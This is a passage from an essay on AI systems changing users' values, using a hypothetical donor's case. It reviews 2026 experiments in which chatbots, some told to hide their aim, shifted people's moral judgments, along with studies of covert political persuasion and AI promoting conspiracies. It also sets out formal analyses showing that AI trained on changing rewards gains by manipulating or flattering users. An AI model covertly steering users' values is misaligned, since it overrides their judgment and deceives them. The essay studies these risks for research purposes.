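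Partial convergence seems the most likely of the three, though the evidence for it is thin. Reflection can then rule out some orders but not narrow the rest to one. If nearly every careful way of reflecting would take Maya from pianos to nets, it matters less that the AI happened to choose the one she followed. If they split evenly between the two, the AI's choice of arguments may explain her order better than anything about her, and this is also when she most needs to decide for herself. The AI can't test this by restarting her reflection, because she can't unhear an argument. It can simulate conversations that present the arguments in different sequences, but the results would only be forecasts. If half of the simulated Mayas choose nets and half choose pianos, the AI should tell Maya before she confirms the order.

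## What experiments show about values changed by talking with AI

Simulated versions of Maya can only yield forecasts, but researchers have also had real people discuss moral questions with AI systems and measured how their judgments changed. Two such experiments appeared in April 2026. Experiments can test how people respond to arguments, which all the main views partly depend on, but no questionnaire can measure whether a changed judgment carries a person's authority.

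### One chatbot for duties and one for consequences

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, built two chatbots on GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in 2024. One reasoned from moral rules and duties, and the other from whatever would produce the most well-being overall. The experiment had three stages, which 124 people completed:

1. They judged 20 moral dilemmas alone.
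2. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of the two chatbots, which the researchers had assigned at random, and then judged it again.
3. Two weeks after that, they judged the same dilemmas alone once more.

Someone who refuses to harm one person to save five may be following a rule, or may just doubt that the harm is worth it. To separate these motives, Lyu and colleagues used a method that the psychologists Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski published in 2013. In ten of the dilemmas, causing harm leads to the better overall result. In the other ten, similar harm achieves too little to be worth it, so rules and consequences both count against it. If a is the share of harms a person rejects in the second group and b the share she rejects in the first, her inclinations toward consequences (U) and duties (D) are

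U = a − b

D = b / (1 − U)

Someone who rejects nine of the ten pointless harms and six of the ten useful ones has a U of 0.3 and a D of about 0.86. If her answers followed consequences perfectly, U would be 1 and the formula for D would divide by zero. The researchers excluded one participant for this reason.

The average scores below are in units of roughly one standard deviation, a measure of how much people differ from one another.

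| Chatbot | Inclination | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duties | Duties | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Duties | Consequences | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Consequences | Duties | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Consequences | Consequences | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

Each chatbot strengthened the inclination it argued from and had no significant effect on the other inclination. Right after the conversations, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in their inclination toward duties and 0.98 in their inclination toward consequences, which psychologists would call large differences. Two weeks later, the differences had fallen to 0.53 and 0.73.

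This study had no group that judged the dilemmas without an AI, so it can't show how much people's judgments would have changed just from thinking about the dilemmas again. But the two groups started out alike and differed only in which chatbot they talked to, so the chatbots must have caused the difference in their final judgments.

Lyu and colleagues conclude from the follow-up that participants had internalized the arguments. They may be right, but the follow-up used the same 20 dilemmas that participants had discussed. Someone might remember deciding that it was fine to divert the trolley and repeat that answer without having changed any general commitment. New dilemmas would have been a better test. The researchers also say that the shift toward duties faded while the shift toward consequences remained stable, but the declines were 0.23 and 0.16 respectively, and so small a difference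 is weak evidence for that contrast.

Even if the new judgments had lasted for years, that wouldn't show they were the participants' own. Elsa's love of jazz outlasted her time in the cult. On Mele's account, a value may be more suspect because the person can't get rid of it. Persistence does help show whether Maya's concern for distant children is a commitment or one evening's mood. If she still has it two weeks later, it probably wasn't just a mood.

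### Policies that the chatbots never discussed

Lyu and colleagues ran a second study with 274 Americans, including a group that judged the dilemmas without an AI. Compared with that group, people who talked to the duty-based chatbot scored 0.77 standard deviations higher on duties and 0.75 lower on consequences. People who talked to the other chatbot scored 0.67 higher on consequences and about the same on duties.

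Everyone then used a seven-point scale to rate 11 proposed policies, including full freedom to choose abortion, mandatory vaccination, the death penalty, torture of terrorists and a ban on most private guns. The chatbots had argued about dilemmas, and none of these policies had come up as a political question.

The stronger inclination toward duties was accompanied by less support for ten of the policies and less willingness to vote for all 11. Support fell most for abortion, by about half a point, and many of the other drops were closer to a quarter of a point. The consequence-based chatbot had no detectable effect of this kind. It is strange that one shift turned people against both gun restrictions and torture, since the same people seldom oppose both. Lyu and colleagues suggest that thinking about duties makes people reluctant to approve anything that might violate one, so they prefer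 to leave things as they are.

That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. The researchers assigned chatbots at random but couldn't do the same with moral inclinations. The conversations might have made people more cautious in general, which could have both raised their duty scores and lowered their support for new policies. Several of the estimates are barely distinguishable from zero.

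If the effect is real, Maya's conversation about distance might change instructions she gives the AI on matters unrelated to nets. The next morning, she might tell it to stop paying for a piano competition without being able to say why the competition now seems frivolous. If she had consciously reasoned from nets to pianos, she could review that reasoning, but here she may not notice that one led to the other. An AI that suspects a connection should mention it before it cancels the competition.

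### Pushing ratings toward the other side of the scale

The second experiment used a chatbot with a hidden aim. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, recruited 53 people at the University of Hong Kong (average age 23). Participants rated eight acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who does poor work, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). After rating each of four acts, they discussed it for five minutes with a chatbot that ran on a ByteDance model. After rating each of the other four, they chatted for five minutes about something neutral, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. They rated each act again right after the conversation, and 47 of them rated the acts a third time about two weeks later.

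The chatbot was instructed to lower a participant's rating if it started above 5 and raise it if it started below 5. If the first rating was exactly 5, the chatbot chose a direction at random. It was instructed never to reveal the direction.

Ratings moved in the direction the chatbot pushed them. Among the 26 returning participants whom it had pushed in both directions, low ratings rose from an average of 3.19 to 4.44, and averaged 4.67 two weeks later. High ratings fell from 7.49 to 7.10 and then to 6.97. The average for acts that participants hadn't discussed stayed close to 5.4 throughout.

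However, extreme ratings tend to become less extreme when people rate again, even if nobody has tried to persuade them. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. For example, a student who has just quarreled with her own boss might give the manager an 8, but a 7 on a calmer day. Teng's chatbot always pushed toward the middle, so regression would make it look successful whether it pushed up or down. The flat average for the undiscussed acts doesn't rule this out, because high ratings that fall and low ratings that rise cancel out.

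Teng and colleagues checked for regression to the mean by dividing the undiscussed acts into those with high and low first ratings. Neither group's ratings changed significantly within five minutes, while those of the discussed acts did, so regression doesn't explain the immediate effect. The evidence for a lasting effect is less clear. Two weeks later, the high ratings of undiscussed acts had fallen too, while the ratings that the chatbot had lowered stayed about where they were. Teng and colleagues interpret this as persuasion that lasted. But because the undiscussed acts had also fallen, less of the drop in the discussed acts can be attributed to the chatbot. Their checks compare the first rating with the second and the second with the third. To isolate a lasting effect, they would need to compare the whole change from first to third, using discussed and undiscussed acts that started with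 similar ratings.

The overall measure of persuasion has the same weakness. When an act's rating falls from 8 to 7, the measure counts the drop as movement in the chatbot's direction if the act was discussed, but as a negative change if it wasn't, so regression to the mean can widen the gap between the two conditions.

Before making this comparison, the researchers also removed two people whose scores were more than two standard deviations from the average. In a group of 53, two or three people would typically be that far from the average on any measure by chance. With those two removed, the difference at follow-up was barely significant (p = 0.043), so the removal could have affected the result.

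### Whether the effect grew stronger

Teng and colleagues report that the effects grew stronger over the two weeks. This claim depends on the effect sizes they give, which rose from 1.576 right after the conversation to 2.269 at follow-up for stricter judgments, and from 0.735 to 1.038 for more lenient ones. The average ratings moved slightly further in the chatbot's direction, but the differences between the second and third ratings weren't close to significant.

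These numbers look like a mistake. When the same people give ratings twice, a common effect size is

d = average change / standard deviation of the individual changes

For stricter judgments, the average change right after the conversation was 1.25 points. With 26 people, the reported p-value of 0.001 implies a d of about 0.8 and a standard deviation of about 1.6. So the 1.576 published as d appears to be the standard deviation, and the other three numbers fit the same pattern. If that is right, the effect sizes for stricter judgments would be 0.79 right after the conversation and 0.65 later, and those for more lenient judgments would be 0.54 and then 0.51. In the larger group of 47, the shift toward leniency would be 0.61 and then 0.64. These are still considerable effects for a five-minute chat, but they didn't grow noticeably.

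### Whether participants noticed

Teng and colleagues also say that participants were unaware of the influence. They infer this because participants found the persuasive chatbot and the neutral one about equally likable and convincing. But people can notice that a salesman is steering them and still like him. It is also hard to compare how convincing the two chatbots were when one discussed nepotism and the other discussed cats. The researchers could have asked participants what they thought the chatbot was trying to do.

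Participants' favorable ratings of an AI are poor evidence in other settings too. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), AI models argued for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. The models could substantially raise or lower belief in the theories. Participants rated the models that promoted conspiracies as more informative and collaborative than the ones that debunked them.

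### Questions can steer too

An AI may influence Maya's values even if it only asks questions and never makes an argument. Teng's chatbot, for example, was instructed to steer people mostly through questions and comparisons. It was supposed to bring up things like foreseeable harm and the obligations of the person's role to make a judgment stricter, and the person's motives and the pressure of the situation to make it more lenient. It also had to end every reply with a question.

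A good teacher might ask about all of these things, but the chatbot asked selectively. If Maya's AI asks how many lives a piano could pay for but never asks what will happen to the students, it can steer her toward a particular conclusion without stating it.

The experiment can't show how much of the change came from this selection. Any discussion might have made people's ratings more moderate by reminding them that there were arguments on the other side. To find out, the researchers could have decided at random whether to push each rating up or down, or had a third chatbot ask about both sides. Lyu's experiment is better evidence that the AI's aim affects the result, because its researchers assigned that aim at random.

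The ratings also measure something narrower than values. A participant may rate the manager's favoritism a 6 instead of an 8 and still care about fairness as much as before. Teng and colleagues asked how much punishment each person in the scenarios deserved, and the chatbot's overall effect on those answers was small at first and gone by the follow-up. For Ammann, a genuine change in values must show in how a person reasons and acts, and it is doubtful that the changes in these experiments do.

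### What happens in ordinary conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's Claude outside any experiment, during one week in December 2025. They had AI models classify the conversations to protect users' privacy.

They wanted to know how often an AI might leave people with false beliefs, with value judgments that don't reflect their own values, or with actions that don't fit those values. They illustrate the second problem with someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. She knows the facts and thinks the forest matters, but while talking with an AI she is pressured, without realizing it, into the view that economic needs should come first. The reverse could happen to someone who starts out favoring development.

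A single conversation seldom reveals what a person's authentic values are, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for distortion. They sorted conversations into four levels:

- **None.** The AI helps the user clarify her own values and offers several perspectives.
- **Mild.** The user occasionally asks for the AI's opinion about values but keeps the final say.
- **Moderate.** The user regularly relies on the AI for value judgments, with requests like "tell me if I'm a good person".
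- **Severe.** The user systematically hands over moral judgment, with statements like "I only trust your ethical guidance".

Maya's conversation belongs in the first group if the AI pointed out the conflict between her beliefs and laid out the ways to resolve it. If it told her that nets were the only decent choice, and she often let it settle such questions, her case would be closer to the third group.

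Between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations had severe potential for distorted value judgments. In the 7,883 conversations with moderate or severe potential that the researchers examined, users nearly always asked for the AI's moral verdict and rarely pushed back. Most often they wanted a judgment about someone else's character, such as whether a partner was manipulative. Moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 percent of those about software development.

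These rates are rough. The classifier's ratings were within one level of human raters' more than 95 percent of the time, but the scale has only four levels, and this measure treats "mild" as close enough to "moderate".

The categories also measure how people made a judgment, not whether it changed. A woman who asks Claude whether her sister treated her badly may get the answer she already believed, and someone like Maya may change a deep value in one good conversation without handing over any judgment.

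### Why regret is a weak sign

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that distortion had actually occurred, and found them for beliefs in 0.048 percent of the conversations and for actions in 0.018 percent. Some users, for example, sent messages that Claude had drafted and later wrote things like "it wasn't me". The researchers detected no case of a distorted value judgment.

The researchers warn against concluding that no users' value judgments were distorted. They could generally detect a case only if the user expressed something like regret in the same conversation. They could therefore miss users who regretted taking Claude's advice but never came back to say so, and users who hadn't noticed any influence. Their method can pick up such cases, since they report some conversations with signs of distorted value judgments in a separate set that users had rated. Users gave those conversations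 a thumbs-up less often than average, but they gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, where nothing had visibly gone wrong yet.

Regret is also least likely when a value has changed most completely. Someone who sent a message she didn't mean can compare it with what she still cares about, but Beth has only her implanted values to judge by. Most users who showed signs of distorted beliefs expressed continued belief instead of regret, and a thoroughly changed value may be even harder to question than a distorted belief.

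People also regret changes that were their own. A man who gives up a well-paid job on principle may wish he hadn't when the rent is due, though he still accepts the principle. If Maya tells her AI in March that she misses the piano teachers' letters, she may only be sad about what she gave up for the nets. The AI should ask whether she wants to change the order before it treats her sadness as proof that the order was never hers.

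### Covert nudges and open arguments

Users of Teng's chatbot had to discuss the subject it was meant to influence, an advantage most persuaders lack. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested a more ordinary situation by randomly dividing 3,160 people into three groups for eight weeks. The first group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot, and the third did the same and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

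The eight weeks of covert persuasion changed opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation changed them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these changes are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger AI persuasion poses to democracies, since chatbots can't force people into such conversations.

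The study measured opinions about one policy, and people may hold their values more firmly than such opinions. It also doesn't show that hidden persuasion fails once a subject has come up. Few people chat about economic policy every day, but Maya's AI handles her foundation's spending, so it has a reason to bring up the subject with every purchase. The AI argued openly and Maya was willing to listen, so her conversation was also the kind that had the larger effect.

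An open argument gives a person the chance to argue back, but she may not use it. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. An AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that they were talking to another person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many people in the pilot studies thought an AI's position was fixed or that it couldn't really hold an opinion, so there seemed little point in trying to persuade it.

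If that applies to Maya, she might have raised the objection about other donors with a friend but dropped it with the AI because she believed arguing with an AI is pointless. She would still have had the capacity for reflection that Dworkin's later definition requires, but her reason for dropping the objection would have had nothing to do with the merits of nets. The AI could ask her for the strongest objection she can think of and take it seriously.

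In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders, including champion debaters, in 18,978 conversations. The AI systems were consistently more persuasive, mainly because they could supply more information more quickly. After coaching, the experts could match an AI limited to human speed and message length. This gives some support to the worry that an AI could send Maya more replies than she has time to check. Slowing it down might remove much of its advantage without keeping any argument from her.

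In the last of these studies, AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children. That is close to what happened to Maya, but it doesn't show the donors' values changed. Many of them presumably cared about children already and only needed to be asked. The study also used newer systems than Lyu's, which suggests GPT-4o isn't a good guide to how persuasive a current model could be.

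### When people learn about the influence

An experimenter could run Christman's later test by telling participants how the chatbot had tried to influence them and asking whether they still stood by their new judgments. Lyu and Teng both asked for the same judgments again two weeks later, which tests whether the changes lasted rather than whether participants stood by them after learning how they had been influenced.

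Costello and colleagues came closer to this with factual beliefs, finding that later corrections could reverse the belief in conspiracies that an AI had created. Telling the AI to give only accurate information also made it much less effective at promoting conspiracies. Neither remedy applies easily to Maya's case, because no fact about pianos will show that her new value was a mistake, and an AI could argue for nets or for pianos without saying anything false.

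A smaller study gives some idea of how people respond to an AI's assessment of their values. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) had 20 people text with a chatbot for a month, then showed each person a chart of the values an AI had inferred from the conversations beside a chart based on the person's answers to a questionnaire. The AI's estimates matched the questionnaire moderately well, but the AI tended to overestimate how much people valued independence and underestimate how much they valued tradition.

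Yun, Taranova and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* that five of the 20 participants preferred the AI's chart to their own. One realized she had misread some of the questions. Another said she tended to pick middle answers because of Korean norms, so the AI may have described her better than she had described herself. Other participants found the AI's explanations so persuasive that they immediately revised their view of themselves. Several noticed in the moment that they were trusting the AI too readily.

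So noticing an influence doesn't necessarily stop it. It is also hard to tell whether these people discovered values they already held or adopted the ones the AI described. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) warns that users may mistake arguments that a chatbot introduced for their own clarified views. In a year, for example, Maya might sincerely say that she had always cared most about distant children. Her AI could show her the transcript, which would at least remind her that she once considered buying pianos acceptable.

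### What the results mean for the main views

Even if informed reflection shows what people really want, these experiments are rather poor evidence of what that is. Each of Lyu's participants talked to only one chatbot. In the second study, the two chatbots moved people's concern for consequences in opposite directions, so on average at most one of them can have moved it closer to what those people would want after full reflection. This doesn't refute the idea that reflection converges. Lyu and colleagues could test that idea by having everyone talk to both chatbots, half in each order. If the two groups still differed afterward, that would be evidence of path dependence.

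The view that a person's current commitments decide which values carry her authority fits the results easily. On this view, if one of Lyu's participants still holds her new judgments two weeks later, her assistant should treat them as hers, whichever chatbot she talked to. But Franklin-Hall also requires that a person be answerable for a change. The experiments recorded verdicts on cases, which don't show whether a participant could explain what she used to think and why she gave it up. A follow-up could easily ask for that explanation.

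The experiments provide less evidence about whether people feel alienated from their revised values. Someone can approve of diverting a trolley and still feel sick at the thought, and participants don't have to live with the consequences of their questionnaire answers. A better test would follow people who had changed how they spent their own time or money, and find out after six months whether they cared about the new purpose.

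For people who judge a changed value by how the change happened, the most useful findings are about the conditions of the conversation. Participants argued back less because they thought they were talking to a machine, and the AI lost much of its advantage when it had to slow down. Neither finding by itself makes a changed value illegitimate, but both suggest ways to give Maya a larger part in the process.

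The random assignment in Lyu's study matters most to those who care about control. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a chatbot, and that assignment explains much of the difference between the two groups afterward. So at least for duties and consequences, a model like GPT-4o fails the test of whether a method is tied to its conclusion, because the same method would have worked for another conclusion too. However, *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that AI conversations made people less confident in their political views for up to 21 days, but couldn't make them more confident even when the AI was instructed to.

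Universities may also assign students to teachers at random. If one student is taught by a follower of Kant and her roommate by a utilitarian, they may leave with different moral views, but people would still regard those views as the students' own. The comparison is less reassuring when the person making the assignment wants a particular result. A registrar who put every student in the utilitarian's class so that they would give more to charity would deserve some blame, and so would the developer of an AI that always made the argument for nets. Even then, a student who comes to agree with the utilitarian still has the authority to decide where her money goes.

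## Which version of a person an AI should obey when it can change that person

Developers train AI systems largely by rewarding some results over others. If Maya's values never changed, a developer could learn them once and reward her AI for satisfying them. But the AI can change her values, so the developer also has to decide whether to base the reward on the values of the Maya who loves pianos or the Maya who wants nets.

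### A person whose scores can change

Researchers often describe an AI's task as a Markov decision process. The AI takes an action, the world moves from one state to another, and a reward function that never changes scores the step. The AI looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that earns the highest total score on average.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, let it change. Their model has five parts:

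- S, the possible states of the world
- Θ, the possible "cognitive states" of the person
- A, the actions open to the AI
- T, the probability of each next state of the world and the person, given their present states and the AI's action
- R_θ, a separate reward function for each cognitive state θ

A person's cognitive state includes everything that affects how she rates the AI's actions, including her beliefs and moods, so it can change even when her values don't. This happens when Maya learns that a school on her list already has three pianos. Carroll and colleagues use this broad notion partly because the usual methods of learning what people want can't reliably separate values from beliefs and moods.

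One of their examples is a man whose AI could turn him into a conspiracy theorist. He now wants the AI never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he later comes to believe them. If he became a believer, he would want the AI to always show him conspiracy theories, even if he later stopped believing them. They call such cases normatively ambiguous because no single policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have.

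### Maya in numbers

Maya's case is normatively ambiguous too. Suppose her two selves score the foundation's purchases like this:

| | Pianos | Nets |
|---|---|---|
| Original Maya | 10 | 3 |
| Revised Maya | 4 | 12 |

If the AI leaves her alone, it will go on buying pianos. If it persuades her, it will buy nets. What it should do depends on whose scores count:

1. If it serves the original Maya, leaving her alone earns 10 and persuading her earns 3, so it keeps quiet.
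2. If it serves whichever Maya results, leaving her alone earns 10 and persuading her earns 12, so it persuades her.
3. If both Mayas have to prefer the change, the original Maya blocks it.

The second rule compares a score from one Maya with a score from the other, which is hard to interpret. The revised Maya may just be more excitable and score everything twice as high. Halving her scores to correct for this gives 2 for pianos and 6 for nets, and then the AI should keep quiet under this rule, because 10 is higher than 6. The first and third rules avoid this problem because they only compare scores from the same Maya.

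The first rule has a different drawback. Suppose Maya's sister changes Maya's mind over dinner, and Maya orders nets the next morning. An AI that still serves the original Maya, who scored pianos at 10 and nets at 3, would ignore the order. It would also have had a reason to withhold the dinner invitation from her.

The second rule gets the order right, because Maya now prefers nets by 12 to 4. But it also gives the AI a reason to produce that order. So a rule can be reasonable for deciding which order to follow and still be a bad training target.

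### Eight things an AI could maximize

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which in Maya's case work out as follows:

| Objective | Whose scores count | What the AI does with Maya | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Maya as she is at each moment | Persuades her if enough purchases lie ahead | Rewards making her easier to please |
| Final reward | Maya at the end | Persuades her | Ignores what her earlier selves minded |
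| Initial reward | Maya at the start | Keeps quiet | Locks in her old values |
| Natural shifts reward | The Mayas who would have existed without the AI | Keeps quiet | Gives up on helping her improve her values |
| Constrained real-time reward | Maya at each moment, but the AI may not alter how her values develop | Keeps quiet | Often leaves the AI almost nothing to do |
| Myopic reward | Maya now, for the next step only | Buys the next piano | Can't plan, and may still influence her |
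| Privileged reward | A version that someone has picked as correct | Depends on the pick | Somebody has to pick |
| ParetoUD | Every Maya she could become | Keeps quiet | One dissenting self can block a change |

Under real-time reward, the result depends on how far ahead the AI plans. Suppose it can persuade Maya only by buying a first shipment of nets while she still loves pianos. She scores that purchase at 3 and every later one at 12. Persuading her earns 3 + 12(n − 1) over n purchases, while leaving her alone earns 10n. The AI therefore leaves her alone if it plans for four purchases (39 against 40) but persuades her if it plans for five (51 against 50).

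Carroll and colleagues prove a similar result for a class of simple cases in which a person has two possible reward functions and can't change back. If the changed person can give higher scores on average, an AI that maximizes her scores and plans far enough ahead will change her. They think recommendation systems that maximize clicks over time come close to having this objective.

Training systems to optimize only one step ahead prevents slow campaigns of influence, but it can encourage other kinds of influence. A headline that promises more than the article delivers gets a click now but loses the reader's trust later, and only a system that optimizes further ahead will account for that loss. Carroll and colleagues mention that avoiding such clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

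Final reward gives the AI even more freedom, because a person's earlier objections don't count. Carroll and colleagues compare it to the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings. The raters judge an answer after reading it, so a model can raise its score by flattering them, sounding authoritative or leaving out awkward facts.

Under initial reward, only a person's original values count, so an AI gains nothing from giving him new ones for their own sake. It may still have to change him to give his original self what he wanted. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI could motivate him to, and he will hate being a poet once he is one. An AI that serves his initial self should turn him into a poet and keep him one, though he would then rate each further period of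 that life at −10.

Serving the original Maya protects her from influence in the example because she scores nets at only 3, but it doesn't always. If she most wanted a concert hall that only a ruthless fundraiser could pay for, the same rule might require the AI to make her ruthless, even if she stopped caring about music along the way.

The two objectives based on how Maya would have developed without the AI protect her better, but they are too restrictive, since people use tutors and therapy chatbots to change themselves. Privileged reward works well if someone has picked the right version of Maya, but people disagree about which version that is. Carroll and colleagues put Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition in this category.

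Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk rewarding influence that people may not want or are impractically cautious. Their tiny examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would. The examples assume that the AI already knows every score a person would give, whereas a real AI would have to learn them. Since the objectives fail even with this knowledge, the result suggests that better measurement wouldn't solve the problem.

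### When every self has a veto

The last objective, ParetoUD, deserves a closer look because Carroll and colleagues designed it to allow good influence. A policy π is "unambiguously desirable" if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing) for every θ in Θ

where EU_θ is the expected total score by the reward function R_θ. The AI then chooses a policy from this group that no other member of the group beats for one self without being worse for another.

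Persuading Maya fails the test because the original Maya gives it 3 and gives doing nothing 10, even though the revised Maya prefers it by 12 to 4. Θ also contains every other state Maya could reach, so if she could end up in a cult that regards malaria nets as sinful, that version of her gets a veto too.

The test can even block a change that the original Maya would welcome. Suppose she tells the AI that if she is wrong about distant children, she wants to find out, even if it means giving up the pianos. She still scores nets at 3 because she hasn't found anything out yet, so the test bars the AI from starting the conversation she asked for. It would also have barred an AI from arranging a lunch between the man who disinherited his daughter and the son-in-law he later came to love.

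Maya's scores cover pianos and nets, but not how she came to prefer one or the other. Her four numbers would be the same if the AI had hypnotized her. Carroll and colleagues make this point about the conspiracy theorist, whose numbers would also fit a different story in which the influence looks desirable. Anyone who thinks it matters how a person's values change therefore has to put more into the model than these scores.

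They suggest letting people rate the change itself. Suppose the original Maya adds 8 points to her score of 3 for nets if an honest argument changes her mind, and subtracts 20 if hypnosis does. She then scores nets at 11 after an argument and −17 after hypnosis, compared with 10 for pianos. Both the original and the changed Maya then accept the argument, and the original Maya still blocks the hypnosis.

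This seems to me the most promising repair, but the details are awkward.

If Maya gives the 8 points for any honest discussion, even one that doesn't change her views, then a discussion followed by pianos scores 18, and the AI has a reason to argue badly for nets. If she gives them only for a change of mind, the AI has a reason to persuade her. With a bonus of exactly 7, an AI that serves the original Maya would gain nothing either way, but nobody can measure a person's wishes that precisely.

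### Constructive Alignment

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, build on this model. They object that ParetoUD would probably recommend doing nothing in most real situations, and they regard influence on people's preferences as natural and unavoidable. Their version tracks a person's beliefs separately from her preferences. It also separates what the AI does from how it presents information and options, which designers and institutions control. The AI tries to improve the person's well-being over time, within five constraints:

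- **Inner coherence.** It may not cause too much conflict among her short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values.
- **Reflective endorsement.** Looking back from the end of the period, she should not be too dissatisfied with how things went.
- **Bounded influence.** Her preferences may not move too far from where they would have been under some baseline policy.
- **Epistemic integrity.** The factual beliefs behind her preferences may not become less accurate.
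- **Empowerment under uncertainty.** The less sure the AI is about what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

Reflective endorsement has the same weakness as final reward, since the revised Maya will look back and approve, and so will Beth, whose brainwashers left her delighted with her new values. Beth is also coherent, but Maya is not, because she now thinks children's lives come first but still sees herself as someone who puts pianos in schools. Requiring endorsement and coherence could therefore allow the brainwashing and forbid the honest argument.

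Bounded influence is the constraint that should stop the brainwashing. If Δ(t) is the gap at time t between Maya's expected preferences with the AI and under the baseline, Kanwal and Tran require that

Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ for every t

where B is the total influence allowed and δ is the most allowed at any one time. Because the first formula adds up the gap at every step, a lasting change keeps using up the allowance. If the conversation leaves Maya 0.6 away from the baseline and B is 6, she reaches the limit after ten months, and from then on the AI can comply only if it has moved her back toward pianos. Kanwal and Tran describe the second formula as a limit on speed, but it caps the size of the gap however slowly the gap opened. To limit speed, they would have to compare each month's gap with the previous month's.

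A lot also depends on the baseline. The conversation moved Maya a long way compared with having no AI, but perhaps not at all compared with hearing the same argument from a thoughtful friend. Kanwal and Tran say that the right baseline varies with the context, and that for education it might be a human tutor. That is sensible, but someone has to decide what kind of influence is normal before using the formula to judge whether there has been too much.

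The constraint on factual beliefs is clearer. It would forbid the AI to exaggerate how many lives a net saves, but it wouldn't restrict the argument about distance, because Kanwal and Tran exclude moral disagreement from it. They present the framework as a starting point and leave the measurements and limits open. Its main advance over the eight objectives is letting a developer combine several partial safeguards instead of relying only on one self's scores.

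### Checks before acting on a revised order

Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic despite their results. People often do an acceptable job of helping friends whose values are changing, without a theory of which version of the friend counts. A careful human adviser who had just changed a client's mind would probably want some checks before acting on the client's new view, and Maya's AI could use the same checks.

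The AI could ask Maya's permission before starting the discussion. This addresses much of the worry about control and gives the earlier Maya a say before her values change. But asking "May I talk to you about whether a piano is worth a child's life?" already makes most of the argument. The AI also chooses when to ask, and Maya may answer differently after a moving school concert than after a school has left its new piano out in the rain. A strict permission rule would keep the AI from raising anything Maya hadn't thought of, though people are often grateful to friends who do that.

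Telling Maya beforehand which way the AI leans would also help with control, and it would satisfy people who think a value loses authority if hidden aims helped form it. This disclosure fails if the AI can't report its leanings accurately. Even an accurate report can backfire if Maya takes it as proof of honesty and checks the argument less carefully. And if she sees the same notice before every conversation, she will soon stop reading it.

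People who trust informed reflection will want Maya to hear an equally strong argument for pianos, but it is hard to decide what "equally strong" means. If it means equally persuasive, the AI may have to make a bad argument as convincing as a good one, such as a case against surgeons washing their hands. If it means equally sound, the AI has to judge how good each argument is, which was supposed to be Maya's job. A more modest version would be to show her the best case that an actual supporter of pianos would endorse, which the piano teacher could write.

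A delay lets the AI find out whether Maya's new value is a commitment or one evening's mood, which matters if the AI should obey her current commitments. It also gives her time to learn more. But the changes in Lyu's experiment had mostly persisted after two weeks, so a short delay is more likely to reveal a mood than to undo persuasion. If the rainy season starts in ten days, waiting a month could also lead to deaths. And if the AI keeps buying pianos in the meantime, the delay favors her old values. It would be fairer to hold the money, except what is needed for any piano the foundation has already promised.

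Maya could also confirm the order with someone else, such as her sister or a different AI. That weakens the first AI's control over the result, unless the second AI has the same leanings. But her friends in the piano world might press her harder than any AI would. The wording of the question can also affect her answer. Kanwal and Tran cite experiments by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, in which people liked a medical treatment better when told how many patients survive than when told how many die, though the odds were the same. "Do you still want to protect two thousand families?" and "Do you still want to abandon twelve schools?" could be about the same order. It would be better to ask her what the foundation should buy.

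Asking Maya to restate her old view fairly tests whether she can answer for the change and retrace her steps. The piano teacher should judge her answer, because an AI that favors nets might be too easily satisfied. Still, articulate people will pass more easily than others who have thought just as hard, and the AI could coach Maya to recite a case that no longer appeals to her. Some good changes also make the old view hard to defend. The man who put his daughter back in his will may be too ashamed to say anything in defense of having cut her out.

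Starting with a small grant for nets appeals to almost everyone. Maya can learn from the results, change her order, and find out whether she cares about the charity's reports, which helps with the worry about alienation. But six months of small grants could also settle the question they were supposed to keep open, because Maya can stop a grant more easily than she can undo its effect on her. Research that Kanwal and Tran review suggests that people often come to value what they chose more and what they rejected less, especially if they were unsure at first. Past investment also makes people persist with failing projects.

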